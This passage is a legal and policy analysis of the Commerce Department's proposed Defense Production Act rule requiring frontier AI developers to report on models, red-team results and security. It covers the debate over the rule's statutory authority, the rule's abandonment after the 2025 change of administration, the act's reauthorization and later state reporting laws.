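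H.R. 7688, which a House committee reported in April 2026, would raise the maximum fine for breaching confidentiality under the DPA from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. The higher fine might discourage an official from passing a training plan to a competitor. But the current statute punishes only willful violations, so a larger fine would do little to stop an official from carelessly leaving an inbox open to hackers.

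## Legal authority and the end of the rule

In all its requests, the Chamber assumed that BIS could lawfully demand the reports. Others disputed this, including Republican members of Congress, free-market think tanks and the attorneys general of 20 states. BIS probably had the authority, although it planned to use the DPA in an unusual way. No court decided whether the rule was lawful, because BIS had not finalized it when the administration changed.

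### BIS's argument

BIS's legal reasoning in the Federal Register runs in four steps:

1. Section 705(a) lets the President collect information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the DPA, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS.
2. Defense suppliers already use AI, and they will need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors.
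3. The government must be ready to act if the supply, reliability or security of these models falls short, so it needs information about all three.
4. The government needs current information to make these decisions, so BIS must conduct an "ongoing assessment" of the industry.

The third step is the most important, because section 705 covers only information that helps the government carry out the act. BIS made that connection fairly well for the supply of models. It wrote that the reports would show whether the government needed to stimulate development, which Title III of the act lets it do with loans, purchases and subsidies.

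The safety reporting is less clearly connected to the act. BIS wanted red-team results partly to make sure that models had "adequate safeguards" against theft or misuse. But it did not say which power under the act it would use if a company's safeguards were poor.

### Whether the act requires an emergency

In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a House subcommittee that the DPA is an emergency power and that there was no emergency. He said the United States already led the world in AI and had no shortage of it. The chair, Nancy Mace, raised a similar objection, according to the hearing transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She said the country was not at war and AI was not going away, so the new powers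 had "no logical sunset".

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, is the best published defense of the reporting requirement. They point out that section 705 does not mention an emergency, and argue that the information must at most be relevant to the national defense, which the act defines broadly.

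They are right that the act's text does not limit it to emergencies. Even Mehra (2025), a critic of the order, quotes the act's aim of meeting defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency" in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center policy brief. A bill to renew the act, H.R. 7688, would let the President use Title I, which covers priority contracts, only in a declared emergency or disaster. The Congressional Research Service describes no such condition for collecting information. The bill's sponsors evidently did not think the act as a whole was already limited to emergencies.

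Chilson's point about shortages is also a weak objection to studying supply, since the government may have to survey an industry to learn whether a shortage is coming. It is a stronger objection to the safety questions, because red-team results are little help in judging whether defense suppliers can obtain enough AI.

### A survey power used as a standing regulation

Critics also argued that BIS was using its power to conduct surveys to regulate. According to Chilson, section 705 surveys usually help the government decide where to spend Title III money to expand production, whereas the order would discourage production by burdening the largest developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told the hearing that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head".

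Representative Tim Burchett asked Thierer and Chilson whether the government had ever used the act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Neither knew of an earlier case. But Chilson wrote in his testimony that section 705 is most commonly used for "industrial base assessments", which extract information from companies. Bullock and colleagues mention an assessment of the American AI sector in 1994. They also cite a 2018 survey of suppliers for the Air Force's C-17 aircraft, with more than ten pages on physical security and cybersecurity. BIS had therefore studied both AI and industrial security before.

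Some of the objections at the hearing did not apply to the rule that BIS proposed six months later. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, and Mace called the order "gatekeeping". The proposed rule asked for the results of tests but did not require companies to run any. It also set no safety standard and did not make developers wait for approval before releasing a model, even if they reported alarming results. The reports might still have led to restrictions later, and Mehra thought they were better suited to informing future regulation than to supporting defense production.

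BIS had a weaker legal case for making the reporting requirement permanent. Bullock and colleagues, who found the main legal objections unconvincing, concede that earlier surveys covered an industry at one point in time and that an indefinite duty to report was unusual. They also quote President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Bush's remark has no legal force, but it shows that even a President who held this power objected to its peacetime use.

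The statute's text still favors BIS. Section 705 lets the government act "by regulation", require reports and make companies keep records. It sets no limit on how long these duties may last. A court that began with the text would probably have accepted regular reports about the supply and security of models used in defense. It might have been more skeptical of BIS's open-ended questions about any "activities or risks" that raised national security concerns.

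The annual schedule the Chamber requested might have made the rule easier to defend, since a yearly questionnaire looks more like the surveys BIS had always conducted, and an expiry date would have helped even more.

### Whether Congress had to decide

Chilson and Huddleston objected that the President was acting while Congress was still debating what to do about AI. Representative Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress was hardly doing anything. By his count, that Congress had passed 31 laws, half of which named post offices. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution also told the hearing that the administration had turned to the DPA because Congress had not acted.

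Connolly's complaint may explain why the White House acted, but Congress's slowness does not give the President legal authority. BIS needed a law that Congress had already passed. Section 705 was one, and the question is how far it extends.

Mehra accepts that section 705 is a plausible legal basis for the reporting requirement, but argues that the order's connection to national defense was too weak. The brief draws on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which the Chamber challenged an order by President Clinton. As Mehra reads the case, a President who relies on a broadly worded statute must show a clear "nexus" between the order and the statute's purposes. Mehra would also require a specific threat and a tangible defense need.

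Mehra's criticism is stronger against the order than against the proposed rule. Mehra quotes the order's concerns about fraud, discrimination, disinformation and displaced workers, which have little to do with defense production. BIS did not rely on those concerns and wrote instead about aircraft, satellites, cyberattacks and weapons. Mehra also thought that courts would probably let a President require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. BIS's questions about the protection of model weights come close to such a requirement.

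Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read a power of great economic or political significance into general statutory language. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Mehra argues that compliance could be expensive, but the brief does not estimate the cost. Compliance would be a small burden for an industry of this size even if it took many times the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated. A challenger would have done better to stress the political importance of AI and the novelty of permanent reporting.

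Mace asked whether the same reasoning could justify demands for sensitive plans in any emerging technology, and Chilson answered that the order offered "no limiting principle". Their concern is reasonable, since almost every important technology has military uses. But Congress wrote section 705 to cover the whole industrial base, so a court could not easily exclude AI just because the same argument would also apply to batteries or computer chips.

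### What the Chamber said about authority

The Chamber did raise the limits of executive power when President Biden issued the order. In an October 30, 2023, statement published with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023), Tom Quaadman, an executive vice president at C_TEC, called the order a step toward a risk-based framework for AI. But he warned that agencies such as the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau should not treat it as a license to do as they pleased. He said all agencies must stay within their mandates from Congress and respect the major questions doctrine.

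"All agencies" includes BIS, so the Chamber could have applied this principle to the proposed rule. It did not do so in the 2023 statement, which does not mention the DPA, and its 2024 letter did not challenge BIS's authority. Thierer had served on the Chamber's AI commission but testified as an R Street fellow, so his criticism of the DPA cannot be treated as the Chamber's.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation wanted BIS to withdraw the proposed rule, which would have spared companies from filing the reports. If BIS had gone ahead with the rule, the Chamber's approach would have been more useful to companies.

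### How the rule ended

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and identify any actions that conflicted with the new administration's policy of strengthening American dominance in AI, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

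BIS does not appear to have published a notice withdrawing the proposal. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the online AI policy archive AGORA, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The archive's copy of the text dates from November 2024, so the entry is only weak evidence of the rule's current status.

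The government's regulatory plan for fiscal year 2026 is better evidence that BIS has dropped the idea. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists BIS's most important planned rules, which concern AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. The reporting rule is not among them. The list is selective, so the omission does not prove that BIS formally abandoned the proposal.

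The same plan says that BIS will formally rescind another Biden-era AI rule, on exports, which it has already stopped enforcing. BIS needed to remove that rule from the regulations because it had been issued. The reporting proposal was never binding, so BIS could leave it unfinished.

There is no evidence that the Chamber's letter stopped the rule. The Chamber had asked for changes, and BIS never published a response to the comments. The election is a much simpler explanation. Trump had promised to repeal the order, as Mehra noted shortly before the inauguration, and BIS had little time to finish a contested rule before he took office.

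### What BIS can still do

The revocation left section 705 in place, along with the delegation in Executive Order 13603. BIS could therefore send AI developers another mandatory survey, as it did in January 2024, without reviving the Biden order. To finish the proposed rule instead, it would have to remove the revoked order from the rule's list of legal authorities and write a new justification for the policy. It would probably also need to seek new comments, since the technology and the government's policy have changed.

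In February 2026, the Trump administration's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic was resisting the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which can compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts. That would go much further than requiring reports. He also observed that Biden's use of the act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the law does not apply to AI at all.

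The legal authority for such a rule depends on Congress keeping the Defense Production Act in force. Most of the act's authorities, including section 705, expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived them in November and extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Later extensions moved the expiration date to September 30, 2026, and then to December 11, 2026.

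These short extensions would have been awkward for a quarterly rule. The notification due on October 15, 2025 would have fallen during the lapse, when BIS might have been unable to enforce it. If the act expired again on December 11, 2026, the same problem would arise with the notification due in January 2027.

H.R. 7688 would provide more stability by extending the act to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to supply information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also bar the President from using the power to obtain sensitive personal information, and create a subcommittee to study how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defense.

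None of these changes would settle whether BIS may require permanent reporting from AI developers. Congress could do so by stating in section 705 whether "industry studies" may continue indefinitely. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged Congress to consider targeted reforms before renewing the act, citing the government's recent, broader interpretations of it.

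### Reporting duties after the rule

Frontier developers now have reporting duties under state law. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires prompt reports of safety incidents. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. That choice of schedule would have addressed much of the Chamber's complaint about BIS's timetable. A June 2026 federal executive order seeks early government access to information about frontier capabilities, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* calls the arrangement formally voluntary, and Holland & Knight (2026) note that the order says it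 does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Customers and officials may still press developers to take part.

The Chamber has favored lighter and more uniform regulation. Richards (2025), who had signed the letter to BIS a year earlier, wrote in October that the Chamber strongly supported the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In December, *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025) praised the President's order against conflicting state AI laws and called on Congress to create a national framework. The BIS rule would not have provided one, because nothing in it overrode state reporting requirements.
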